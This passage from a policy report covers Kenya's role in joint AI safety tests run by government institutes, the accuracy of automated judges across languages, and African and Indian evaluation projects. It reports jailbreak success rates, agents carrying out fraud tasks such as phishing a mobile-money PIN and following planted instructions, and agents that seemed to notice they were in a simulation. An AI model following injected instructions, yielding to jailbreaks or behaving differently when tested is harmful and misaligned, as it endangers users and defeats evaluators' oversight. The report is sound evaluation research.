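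Public procurement avoids part of the problem, because a company that refuses a contract term loses one customer and can keep serving everyone else. A health ministry buying a chatbot could insist on a trial in Kiswahili, the right to publish the results, and the right to cancel if the supplier changes the model. According to Techpoint Africa, Kenya's draft policy would support this with a public register of government AI systems and independent audits of high-risk ones. A government's leverage depends on how much it is buying, and is weakest when a company offers its product or training free, since officials then have little to withhold.

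Incident reporting requires even less of the developer. A government can require local banks, hospitals and phone companies to report harm involving AI, and none of them can easily leave the country to avoid the rule. The reports would give the government figures to use in a negotiation, much as the estimates of failed shipments did in the dispute over cadmium in chocolate, but they would not force a foreign company to fix anything. Reporting mainly requires a form, a legal duty to fill it in, and a few people to read the results, so it is one of the few tasks in the Kenyan institute's proposed mandate that could begin before the institute had any computing power.

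## Joint AI testing by government institutes

Kenya's planned AI safety institute has no law or budget behind it yet, but Kenyan staff have already worked on two tests with the institutes of much richer states. The Network has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual test in 2025, and a test of AI agents that its members carried out in July 2025. Adan and colleagues had found no later joint test by October 2026.

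The members mainly wanted to learn how to test models together. The models they tested are now out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest. The lessons about method are still more useful than the scores, especially those about automated judges in languages other than English.

### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They used three public tests: GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions; and MMMLU, which compares a model's abilities across 14 languages.

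The American, British and Singaporean institutes all gave the model eight worked examples before each maths problem, and two of them used the same examples. Even so, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported scores of 96.4% from the American institute, 94.8% from the British and 89.9% from the Singaporean. The teams then shared their code and read each other's transcripts. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to limits on the text's length. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

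A ministry that received only the first Singaporean figure could not have known that about six points of apparent weakness came from software. The institutes found the error because three teams had run the same test and could compare their logs.

The institutes got different scores on the reading test because they chose to prompt the model differently. The American institute spent more time on its prompts and asked the model to reason before answering, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. The Singaporean and UK institutes gave it basic instructions, and it scored 77.5 and 73.3 respectively.

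Only the American institute ran the multilingual test. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were always in English, which may have widened the gap. The Network also accepted that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to provide much information about the model, though this mattered little for a trial of procedure.

### The multilingual test

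For the second exercise, the institutes translated sets of English prompts into nine languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. This produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, which Singapore ran on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). A complete set had 699 prompts on violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards).

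An automated judge marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and then a person who knew the language marked it too. The published results use the human verdicts and come from a single run in each language, though repeated runs in English and Japanese had given similar totals.

Humans accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. No language fell more than about 10–15% below English. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, particularly outside English. When Japan ran the test itself, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, compared with 33% and 23% for the other model. South Korea's institute found 98 attacks that worked only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English.

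On privacy, both models were less safe in English than in several other languages, by up to about 14 points. The choice of model could also matter more than the choice of language. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by as much as 31 points in a single category, about twice the largest overall gap between English and another language. That result would have been useful to a Kenyan ministry choosing between the two models.

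Kenyan annotators found answers that repeated the question, switched to English, or gave part of a harmful procedure before refusing to continue. In one case, a model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it.

Translation caused some odd results. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotators applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request involved no infringement. French annotators had to accept some answers only because the model had misread the question. In one case, the model was instructed not to discuss space travel, and the user then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the moon landing. The model decoded the question incorrectly, so its answer didn't mention space travel and passed.

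The UK led the cybersecurity part of the exercise. Its institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, in English and Korean, and on a French set of 13,000 prompts. Ten attempts at each produced 800 Cybench samples and 130,000 French samples, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). This summary covers how the members worked together and gives no scores for the hacking tasks.

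Vij and colleagues list other limits: two models cannot represent the whole market, most languages had few annotators, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. In South Korea, four reviewers disagreed in several cases.

### The agent test

The July 2025 test measured whether agents would carry out harmful tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) calls the two agents Model A, a larger closed model, and Model B, a smaller one that anyone can download. Each agent attempted 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, once in each of nine languages, which produced about 2,800 transcripts for human annotators to read.

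Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. These pass rates are far below those from the multilingual test, but some of the failures came from the agents' limited ability. In English, agents couldn't complete about 30% of the harmless tasks, and the scoring rules counted those attempts as fails.

With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, chance can move a score by about eight points either way. Canada found that Model A passed 57.1% of tasks in English, and Kenya found that it passed 50.6% in Kiswahili, so judging from these totals alone, the model may have been equally safe in both languages. The evidence of a difference between English and Korean is stronger because the South Korean institute compared verdicts on the same tasks. It found 50 cases that passed in English and failed in Korean, and only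 nine that failed in English and passed in Korean.

One of Kenya's ten tasks told the agent to pose as a customer-service worker for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and get a customer to reset a mobile-money PIN through a fake link. Annotators in Canada, who handled the results for Telugu, a language spoken in India, found that both agents complied in Telugu after refusing in English. This is good evidence that Kenya's contribution improved the test for other countries too.

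Canada's annotators also found that Model B resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. They suspect that the model was worse at following instructions in Farsi, and they expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their capabilities improve. A government reassured by the good Farsi score could therefore underestimate the risk from the next model.

Some differences in results between languages seem to come from the annotators or translations rather than the languages themselves. The test included 13 fraud tasks in which a harmless request led the agent to a planted instruction. Model A passed four of them in English, one in Mandarin and all 13 in Kiswahili. Using Kiswahili is unlikely to have protected the agent every time. The Kenyan annotators may have read the rules differently, or translating the tools may have stopped the planted instruction from working.

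Seah and colleagues acknowledge problems such as inconsistent translations and disputes over whether some tasks were malicious. They also found at least seven English transcripts in which an agent seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, so agents may behave differently when real money is involved.

In the cybersecurity half of the exercise, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two other downloadable models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 coding tasks. They gave each model ten attempts per task and changed one setting at a time. Changing the prompts or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Doubling each model's output limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) produced almost no extra successes. Using ten attempts instead of five reduced the uncertainty only slightly.

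Those two findings are useful to an evaluator with little money, because five attempts at the lower limit use at most 12.5 million tokens per task, compared with up to 50 million for ten attempts at the higher limit. More capable models might make better use of the higher limit, so an evaluator would need to recheck the findings on a few tasks.

A single attempt per task is much less defensible. On Intercode, one model had mixed results on 57% of the tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model had mixed results on 49%. The fraud and leakage half of the exercise relied on one attempt per task. Its tasks were different, and South Korea's repeated runs there gave steadier averages, but the result on any single fraud task may have been partly luck.

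### How automated judges mislead

The institutes used automated judges because human review is slow, but they also had people review every answer to check the judges' accuracy. In the multilingual test, Vij and colleagues found that automated and human judgments differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including Kiswahili, they differed on 5% or less.

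The ranking is less informative than it looks. Jailbreaking prompts caused the most disagreement outside English, and the Farsi set contained none, so the Farsi test was easier than the Japanese one. Annotators could also see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which probably made them agree with it more often.

In the agent test, Singapore kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet. Disagreement was higher, at 15–36% for the larger of two judges and 23–41% for the smaller, and was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The separate sheet may explain part of the rise, but the tasks were also harder to judge, and the smaller judge, according to its developer, supports only English.

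Several institutes gave figures for their own languages in the agent test:

| Language | Fraud, larger judge | Fraud, smaller judge | Leaks, larger judge | Leaks, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 16% | 20% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Mandarin | 34% | 45% | 52% | 65% |

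Canada put disagreement in Telugu at 35–40% for both judges. Mandarin has the worst figures in the table, which Australia attributes partly to transcripts that the human annotators could not classify. Seah and colleagues exclude these transcripts from their overall comparison, so Mandarin is not among the three worst languages there.

To correct a score, an evaluator needs to know how often the judge catches real failures and how often it wrongly flags safe answers. A disagreement rate alone is not enough. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures, wrongly flags 10% of safe answers, and flags 200 answers out of 1,000, for an observed failure rate of 20%. If *r* is the observed rate, *c* the share of failures caught and *f* the share of safe answers wrongly flagged, the true rate is (*r* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*). Here that is (20 − 10)/(80 − 10), or about 14%.

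About 143 of the 1,000 answers are real failures, and the judge flags 114 of them. It also flags 86 of the 857 safe answers, so over 40% of its 200 flags are wrong.

Suppose the same judge is weaker in Kiswahili, where it catches half of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe answers. If it again flags 20% of answers, the true failure rate is 33%. An evaluator who had checked the judge only in English would report that the model was equally safe in both languages, when it failed more than twice as often in Kiswahili.

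Japan's results from the multilingual test show that this can happen with a real judge. Human annotators found 81 unacceptable answers among 400 from one model, and the judge caught 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It never flagged an answer that the humans had accepted. Using the judge alone would have given failure rates of about 10% and 3%, compared with 20% and 7.5% from the human annotators.

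For the second model, the judge and humans disagreed about acceptability on fewer than 5% of the answers, but the judge missed almost two-thirds of the failures. When most answers are safe, a judge that rates nearly every answer acceptable can agree with humans nearly all the time.

A correction calculated from one model's results may not work for another model. The judge detected 51% of the first model's failures but only 37% of the second's. Using the first figure to correct the second model's score would give a failure rate of about 5%, still below the true rate of 7.5%. With only 30 failures, the difference between the two detection rates could be due to chance, but in that case an evaluator would need more human checking to be confident in either rate.

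A judge's errors can also cancel out in the overall score. Japan's section of the agent report compares one judge with human annotators on one agent's 156 English tasks. Its percentages imply that both passed 88 tasks, but the judge passed 15 more of the openly malicious tasks than the humans did and 15 fewer of those with planted instructions. If the humans were right, the judge got at least 30 tasks wrong despite giving the correct overall score, and a developer who relied on it would have worked on the wrong problem.

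Most of the judges in these tests were too lenient. The most common mistake in the multilingual test was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice. In the agent test, another Kenyan task told the agent to pose as a salesperson and give a customer a payment code to dial. Both agents did so in English and Telugu, but the smaller judge marked this as a failure in English and a pass in Telugu. In Mandarin, both judges were stricter than the humans, so an evaluator can't correct for the judges' errors by adjusting every language's score by the same amount.

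Checking a judge mainly requires fluent readers, clear instructions and enough transcripts containing real failures. Kenya could do this with very little computing power if someone else supplied the transcripts. This modest form of verification would let a Kenyan regulator find out whether to trust a foreign evaluator's Kiswahili scores.

### Who did what

Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten members did in each exercise. This produced 29 records, because the United States did not take part in the agent test. They counted an institute as a leader if it led all or part of an exercise, or wrote the exercise's core method or scoring guides. The table gives each institute's totals out of the exercises in which it had a recorded role.

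| Institute | Ran models | Led | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | None | 2 of 2 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | None | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | None | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | None | None |
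| Kenya | None | None | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | None | None | None |

In all eight cases where an institute led, it also ran models. This is partly to be expected, since running the tests is a large part of leading one. The pattern may also depend on the source. Seah and colleagues credit only Singapore and the UK with leading the two halves of the agent test, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* names Japan as a co-leader. Japan has no recorded model run in that test, so if the Australian account is right, the pattern has an exception.

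There was also a good technical reason to let one institute run all the tests. In the pilot, three institutes used different set-ups and spent weeks finding out why their maths scores differed. The Network found that the second exercise went faster because members had agreed on common prompts and software for the cybersecurity part. However, the central institutes get most of the practice at running and debugging tests, which are the skills a newcomer most needs.

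As a compromise, Australia and Japan each reran a single language in the multilingual test to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Kenya could do the same for Kiswahili in a future exercise. It would need processors for one language instead of ten, and it could check its results against the lead institute's to find mistakes. Australia's government, however, had help from five outside organisations, including a national research agency's data unit and a university, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

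Kenya's role grew between the two exercises. In the first, its staff checked Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the second, they also wrote the ten fraud tasks, built the simulated tools for them, and helped analyse the cybersecurity transcripts. Adan and colleagues report that Kenya and France were the only members outside the lead institutes to contribute new tasks. Seah and colleagues say France's tasks came from AgentDojo, an existing public test, so Kenya may have been the only one of the two to write its tasks from scratch.

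The institutes of Australia, France, South Korea and Kenya contributed substantially to the design of the agent test without leading it. Of the four, only Kenya's did not run a model.

Canada's record looks similar despite the country's wealth. Its staff translated prompts, marked answers and wrote up the results in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, but there is no record of them running a model. Adan and colleagues therefore doubt that income alone explains the divide.

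But Canada's sections of the agent report describe an extra experiment. Canadian staff ran the Farsi and Telugu prompts through Granite Guardian, a small language model that screens requests for harm, and it flagged nearly all the fraud prompts in both languages. The result is of little use without a count of the harmless prompts the filter would also block. Granite Guardian was not one of the agents under test, but this was still a model run, and the records omit it. If it counts, Kenya is the only member with no documented run, and the comparison with Canada becomes much weaker evidence against the importance of money.

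Adan and colleagues acknowledge that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and the Canadian experiment shows how easily a small contribution can be overlooked. Seven of the 29 records are also effectively blank, because the pilot report names only its three leaders and says that other members gave input.

The documents also don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles. If Kenya preferred to leave the computing to Singapore, there is nothing to remedy. If it asked to run models but couldn't afford to, it needs money or access to someone else's machines. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which should help, though officials may be reluctant to say that a partner turned them down.

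Adan and colleagues also observe that the automated judges did worst in the languages of participants with the least control over the tests. That fits Kiswahili, which Kenya checked, and Telugu, which Canada checked. It fits Hindi less well, because India is not a member of the Network and Singapore, which ran the judges, checked the Hindi results itself. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused the errors. Judges trained mostly on English would probably have struggled with Kiswahili whoever ran them, but Kenyan staff might have noticed sooner if they had been able to try several judges before the main test.

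### Who writes the guidance

The Network drew on this work when it moved from running tests to advising others on how to run them. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement and five open questions, which the members published in February 2026 after meeting in San Diego in December 2025. They agreed that evaluators should publish enough detail for others to repeat a test and should include estimates of uncertainty. Even when resources are tight, they agreed, evaluators should check a sample of transcripts or use some other quality control. They also agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures.

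The UK, as coordinator for 2026, led the work of turning these points into detailed guidance, which was ready by the members' July meeting in Seoul. Individual institutes wrote about the open questions, with Singapore covering how to test whole AI systems, Canada what evaluators should publish, and France what to prioritize when resources are short. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists a fourth author, the safety unit of the EU's AI Office. The unit's paper presumably addresses one of the two remaining questions: whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, and how flexible report templates should be.

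Counting the American draft that the guidance builds on and Australia's acknowledged contribution, seven of the ten members have visibly contributed to this work. Japan, South Korea and Kenya have not, though all three may have commented on drafts. Japan and South Korea are rich and had run models in the joint tests, so the ability to run a model doesn't guarantee authorship. Canada, which led none of the tests, wrote one of the papers. A discussion paper takes a few knowledgeable people and some months of their time, so writing one may be a more feasible way for Kenya to shape the guidance than running a test.

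Kenya has a strong interest in shaping joint guidance on AI testing. The July guidance covers automated evaluation, in which, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, a language model often acts as the judge that scores results. Under the February agreement, evaluators should consider other languages, but they are not asked to report how often their judge is wrong in each one. Kenya's section of the agent report already recommends adjusting judges for Kiswahili and investing in annotators who speak it fluently. AISI expects the members to work next on guidance for testing agents. Kenya could propose that evaluators publish a judge's missed failures and false alarms for every language they test, and support the proposal with its own figures.

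## AI tests designed and run in lower-resource countries

Kenya's ten fraud tasks used Singapore's platform and scoring rules. Outside the joint tests, researchers in Africa and India have designed and run their own evaluations, mostly on small budgets. Adan and colleagues mapped twelve African projects that took place between November 2022 and December 2025. Two are Kenya's contributions to the joint tests, and the other ten are a sample of what was visible in public documents, so there are probably more.

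### African projects outside the joint tests

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a model needs before it can transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. It used about 20 hours of high-end processor time, paid for with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. South African university researchers built SAfriSenti, a collection of over 115,000 tweets in five languages, to test whether models can recognise sentiment. They had no outside funding, so they used university computers, bought some cloud services and relied on volunteers to label the tweets. Lelapa AI, a South African company, built a small language model called InkubaLM and tested it on six tasks.

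The table gives Adan and colleagues' ratings of how independent these projects were, along with three tests from the Masakhane research community.

| Project | What it tested | Main resources | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird | Speech recognition in two languages | Foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in five languages | University computers, paid cloud services | High |
| InkubaLM | Its developer's own small model | Free Microsoft credits | Partial |
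| AfroBench | 15 tasks in 64 languages | Google and OpenAI credits | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three tasks in 17 languages | Five short-term sources | Partial |
| Uhura | Science and truthfulness in six languages | OpenAI credits | Partial |

In two medical studies that used African data, all the analysts worked outside Africa. The Barcelona ultrasound study used scans from 120 African patients, and ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting images. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Google Research tested medical language models for cultural bias, using knowledge of herbal remedies from ten African countries. They took this knowledge from published papers and health guidelines, and none of them had an African affiliation.

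The last two projects ran no models. Researchers at Qhala, in Kenya, criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, for neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice. They proposed an alternative but didn't build it. A team led from Rwanda reviewed studies of AI in African universities.

Adan and colleagues call it "extractive collaboration" when outsiders control the machines and most or all of the design, as in the medical studies. That label suits Barcelona better than Georgia Tech, which had no African institution as a collaborator. Adan and colleagues use "dependent innovation" for Masakhane's three tests, which Africans designed but could run only on resources that others controlled. Sunbird, SAfriSenti and InkubaLM fit "constrained independence", in which the evaluators controlled the design and at least some of the resources but had too little money to expand.

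Control over the design alone did not produce more than partial independence in any of the projects. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. So a team that borrows its computing power can't get the top rating, however good its design.

The projects also tested different kinds of models. Sunbird and SAfriSenti worked with models they had trained or adapted themselves, so no outside developer could cut off their access. Uhura tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which Masakhane would not have controlled even with a large grant. Control over computing seems to matter too, since Lelapa owned InkubaLM but Microsoft could withdraw the computing credits. With so few cases, it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from owning the machines and how much from owning the model.

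### Testing on credits and grants

All twelve projects relied on time-limited resources. Adan and colleagues found that none of the access programmes the projects used renews automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to reapply for each project, and none of the commercial programmes publishes its rules on what researchers may publish. A team that wants to test a newer model must therefore apply again, possibly to a company whose earlier model it criticised. Masakhane made a smaller version of AfroBench that is cheaper for others to run, but it doesn't help them get permission to test models.

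Tight budgets also make the results less certain. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested safety in ten African languages with support from the Lacuna Fund and Google.org. When models classified requests as safe or unsafe, the study averaged the results over five wordings of the instructions, but to save money it used only one wording for paid models. It also scored the answers of only some models.

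Testing only downloadable models avoids access fees. In *Inspect India Evals*, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (2026) tested five such models using free software from Britain's AISI. A small model running on the ministry's own machines automatically judged the responses. India can repeat these tests whenever it likes, but they do not cover the commercial models that many Indians use.

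Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, argue that the underlying problem is funding, because evaluators appear wherever somebody requires their work and pays for it. They found fewer than twenty published independent audits or assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. They want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of their funding. Their organisation, Eticas, sells such audits and would benefit from this requirement.

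Some cases suggest that money isn't enough. Amnesty International, which is well funded by the standards of this field, could not complete an audit of a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, because it was refused access. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed a system that predicts teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta and found that the training data were contaminated. It could do this without access only because the system's method was public. A funder could solve the problems of both money and access by paying for the audit and requiring the system's owner to open it to the auditors.

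### How safety varies by language

Experiments in 2023 found that models gave harmful answers much more often in languages with little training data. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that a large safety gap remained between a handful of dominant languages and many others. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that LLM safety research increasingly neglected languages other than English.

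Azime and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on current models. They began with everyday situations in particular African countries and had a language model write two harmless and two harmful requests for each, so that the intent varied within the same setting. Three people from the relevant country checked each situation and labelled each request. The researchers then machine-translated everything, and annotators corrected the translations. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the tested models' answers from 0 to 100 for how well they handled the risk and used the language.

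| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The safety gap between English and the African languages is about two points for the best model and 44 for the worst, Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B is an old, small model that anyone can download and run cheaply, so the people most exposed to the gap may be those who can't afford anything better. The judge model comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, which may have raised that model's score a little, but this can't explain why the other three models did worse in African languages than in English.

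Not all of the 44 points represent harmful answers. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answer was garbled or incomplete. Suppose someone asks in Wolof for help writing a threat, and the model replies with an unrelated sentence fragment. An evaluator who counts only harmful answers will record this as safe, even though the model has no safeguard and may write the threat once its Wolof improves. Canada's annotators suspected something similar about Farsi in the agent test. Evaluators therefore need to record clear refusals separately from useless answers.

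The gap seems to be much smaller in widely used languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models' scores on English prompts with their scores on a mixed set that also includes Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese prompts. Two of the models had perfect scores because their companies' filters blocked every prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other 12 averaged about 0.03 lower on the mixed set, though three scored slightly higher. Because the mixed set includes the English prompts, the drop in the other three languages alone would be about a third larger, which is still small.

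Several smaller tests found gaps too, but their sizes are uncertain:

- *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 when the same prompts were put to it in five other languages, or 9.3% of 375 answers. Another model did the labelling, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers.
- Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found that refusals fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. There were only 14 prompts per language, so a single answer moves the score by seven points.
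- *IndicSafe* (2026) gives a figure of 12.8% for agreement between safety verdicts on the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages. If that means all 12 had to agree, it is less alarming than it sounds. Were each language to match the usual verdict 84% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time.

The five models that the Indian ministry tested refused every harmful request in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. This is reassuring about those requests, but a test that every model passes can't show which is safest. The ministry learned more from questions about India's digital identity and payment systems, on which scores ranged from 20% to 100%. A model could fail by helping with identity fraud or by refusing to explain how to register for a payment service. The ministry knew of no earlier test of this kind, and a foreign evaluator would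 have had little reason to write one.

Test quality also varies by language. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. One project used the same translation process for Hausa and Swahili, with a minimum acceptable quality score of 70. Its Swahili policy documents scored 93.30 and its Hausa ones 66.37, but the project released both. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the process could handle Hausa but failed on policy documents in that language. A developer who read only that the dataset covered ten African languages would not have known that some of its Hausa text fell below the project's own minimum.

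Onuoha and colleagues also found no material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili. People often discuss both subjects indirectly, so a translated English prompt may miss the phrases that a distressed teenager in Kano would use.

### Adapting a bias test for India

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, mostly American ones. Each item contains a description of two people and a question about them. In the ambiguous version, the description doesn't contain the answer, so the model should answer "unknown." A second version adds the missing facts to test whether the model uses them even when they contradict the stereotype.

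Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025) adapted this test for India as *BharatBBQ*. They removed 16 templates that made little sense there, including one about the stereotype that Jewish people are greedy, and left out the categories on race. They changed another 20, replacing an American supermarket with an Indian one and changing which nationalities the terrorism questions named. They kept 164 as they were, because many of the same prejudices, such as those about old age, are also common in India.

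They then wrote 139 new templates, 25 of them about caste. In one template, two people discuss their financial plans, and the model has to say which is business-minded. One of them has a surname common among the Baniya, a caste that Indians associate with trade. To find such stereotypes, the researchers circulated an online form, received 241 responses, and kept ideas that at least three people mentioned. They added others from earlier research and dropped any that they could not confirm in news or academic articles. These checks guard against inventing prejudices, though an online form probably reached few poor villagers, who may know caste prejudice best. Two reviewers had to approve each new template.

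The finished English version has 49,108 examples. The researchers machine-translated them into Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Odia and Assamese, then translated them back into English and scored how similar their meaning was to the original. They accepted translations that scored above 0.75. An annotator for each language corrected the rest, and two annotators per language rated a sample for fluency and accuracy.

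Translating back can catch a lost meaning but not a lost connotation. Tomar and colleagues note that the Hindi *bhaiya* and the Telugu *anna* both mean "brother" and are used to address men, but carry different social associations. Both would come back as "brother" and pass the check. All eight versions also contain the same stereotypes, so the Assamese test covers prejudices that may be common only in Delhi. Writing some templates separately in each language would help, but would make scores harder to compare.

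Scoring was also difficult because the usual bias score for ambiguous questions can miss prejudice. The score is (*S* − *N*)/*T*, where *S* is how often the model picks the stereotyped group, *N* is how often it picks the other group, and *T* is the number of questions. Half of the questions ask who fits the stereotype and half ask who doesn't. Out of 100 questions, a thoroughly prejudiced model would therefore pick each group 50 times and score (50 − 50)/100, or zero.

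Tomar and colleagues therefore added a score that counts both kinds of prejudiced answer, which gives this model (50 + 50)/100, or 1. But a model that never answers "unknown" and picks a group at random would score about 0.5 even if it had no stereotypes. In English, Llama rarely chose "unknown" and scored low on the old measure but high on the new one, so some of its apparent prejudice may have been guessing. Subtracting the answers that go against the stereotype would separate prejudice from guessing.

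The models generally looked more biased on the Indian test than on the original BBQ, even in English. On disability, Llama's bias score rose from 0.11 to 0.33. Tomar and colleagues attribute such increases to the Indian setting, but 21 of the 25 disability templates came from BBQ unchanged. Other revisions, such as a wider choice of groups and more ways of saying "unknown", may explain much of the rise. The stronger argument for the Indian test is that BBQ has no questions about caste.

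A Hindi translation of BBQ would therefore have measured how a model treats American prejudices in Hindi. A model could do well on it and still assume that a Dalit job applicant must be a cleaner. A low score could mean that the model was prejudiced, understood Hindi poorly, or was given a badly translated question. Masakhane's AfroBench has a similar problem because many of its tasks were adapted from English. Adan and colleagues point out that some of the gaps in its results may come from the adaptation and not the models.

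### Tests after release

None of the African benchmarking projects documents access to a model before its release, so the results arrive after the developer has decided to sell it. A government can still use them to choose between products or ask the developer to fix a problem. If the model is downloadable, local researchers can sometimes fix it themselves. When Azime and colleagues trained the downloadable model Tiny Aya Earth on their own examples, its score for recognising unsafe requests in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. They also built a small filter that performs competitively with much larger ones and needs far less computing power.

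These tests reveal little about dangers that are the same everywhere. A model that can find a serious flaw in banking software can do so for a criminal in any country, and questions about caste or Kenyan phone companies won't show whether it has that ability. Measuring it takes cybersecurity specialists and long runs on expensive machines. But a developer's safeguards against misuse can vary by language even when the ability does not, so a tester working in Hausa may find a failure that English-speaking evaluators missed.

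## What different kinds of model access let a state check

The kind of access a state has to a model determines which of the developer's claims it can check. When Masakhane tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it could only send questions and read the answers, and it had no documented access before release. Some evaluators have much more access than this, while others have only the developer's reports.

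| Access | What a state can check | What it can't check | Main cost | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Whether the developer reports a test | Whether the scores are right | Expert readers | Developer |
| Paid black-box access | How the product on sale behaves | What the model could do without its filters | Fees and human checking | Developer or its government |
| Safeguards removed | What the model is able to do | Why it behaves as it does | Specialists and isolated computers | Developer or its government |
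| Before release | Behaviour the developer can still change | Whether the final product will be the same | Staff on standby | Developer or its government |
| White-box access | Some causes of the behaviour | Whether the developer followed its own rules | Specialists and a secure site | Developer or its government |
| Open weights | Behaviour and internals of that model | How closed models behave | Processors | Nobody, once downloaded |
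| Developer's records | What the company did | How the model behaves in new tests | Auditors and lawyers | Developer, unless a law compels it |

### Reports and paid access

The cheapest way to check a model is to read what its developer publishes. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a Norwegian research centre, compares Anthropic's report on two new models with four of its earlier reports and with others from OpenAI and Google. These reports, called system cards, describe how a company built and tested a model. The centre judged how transparent and verifiable the reports were but tested no models itself.

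Kenya's technology ministry could do the same with a few knowledgeable readers. They could check whether a developer reports any tests in Kiswahili, or whether a test with worrying results has disappeared since the last report. But they would have to take the scores on trust. Princeton CITP quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objecting that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves."

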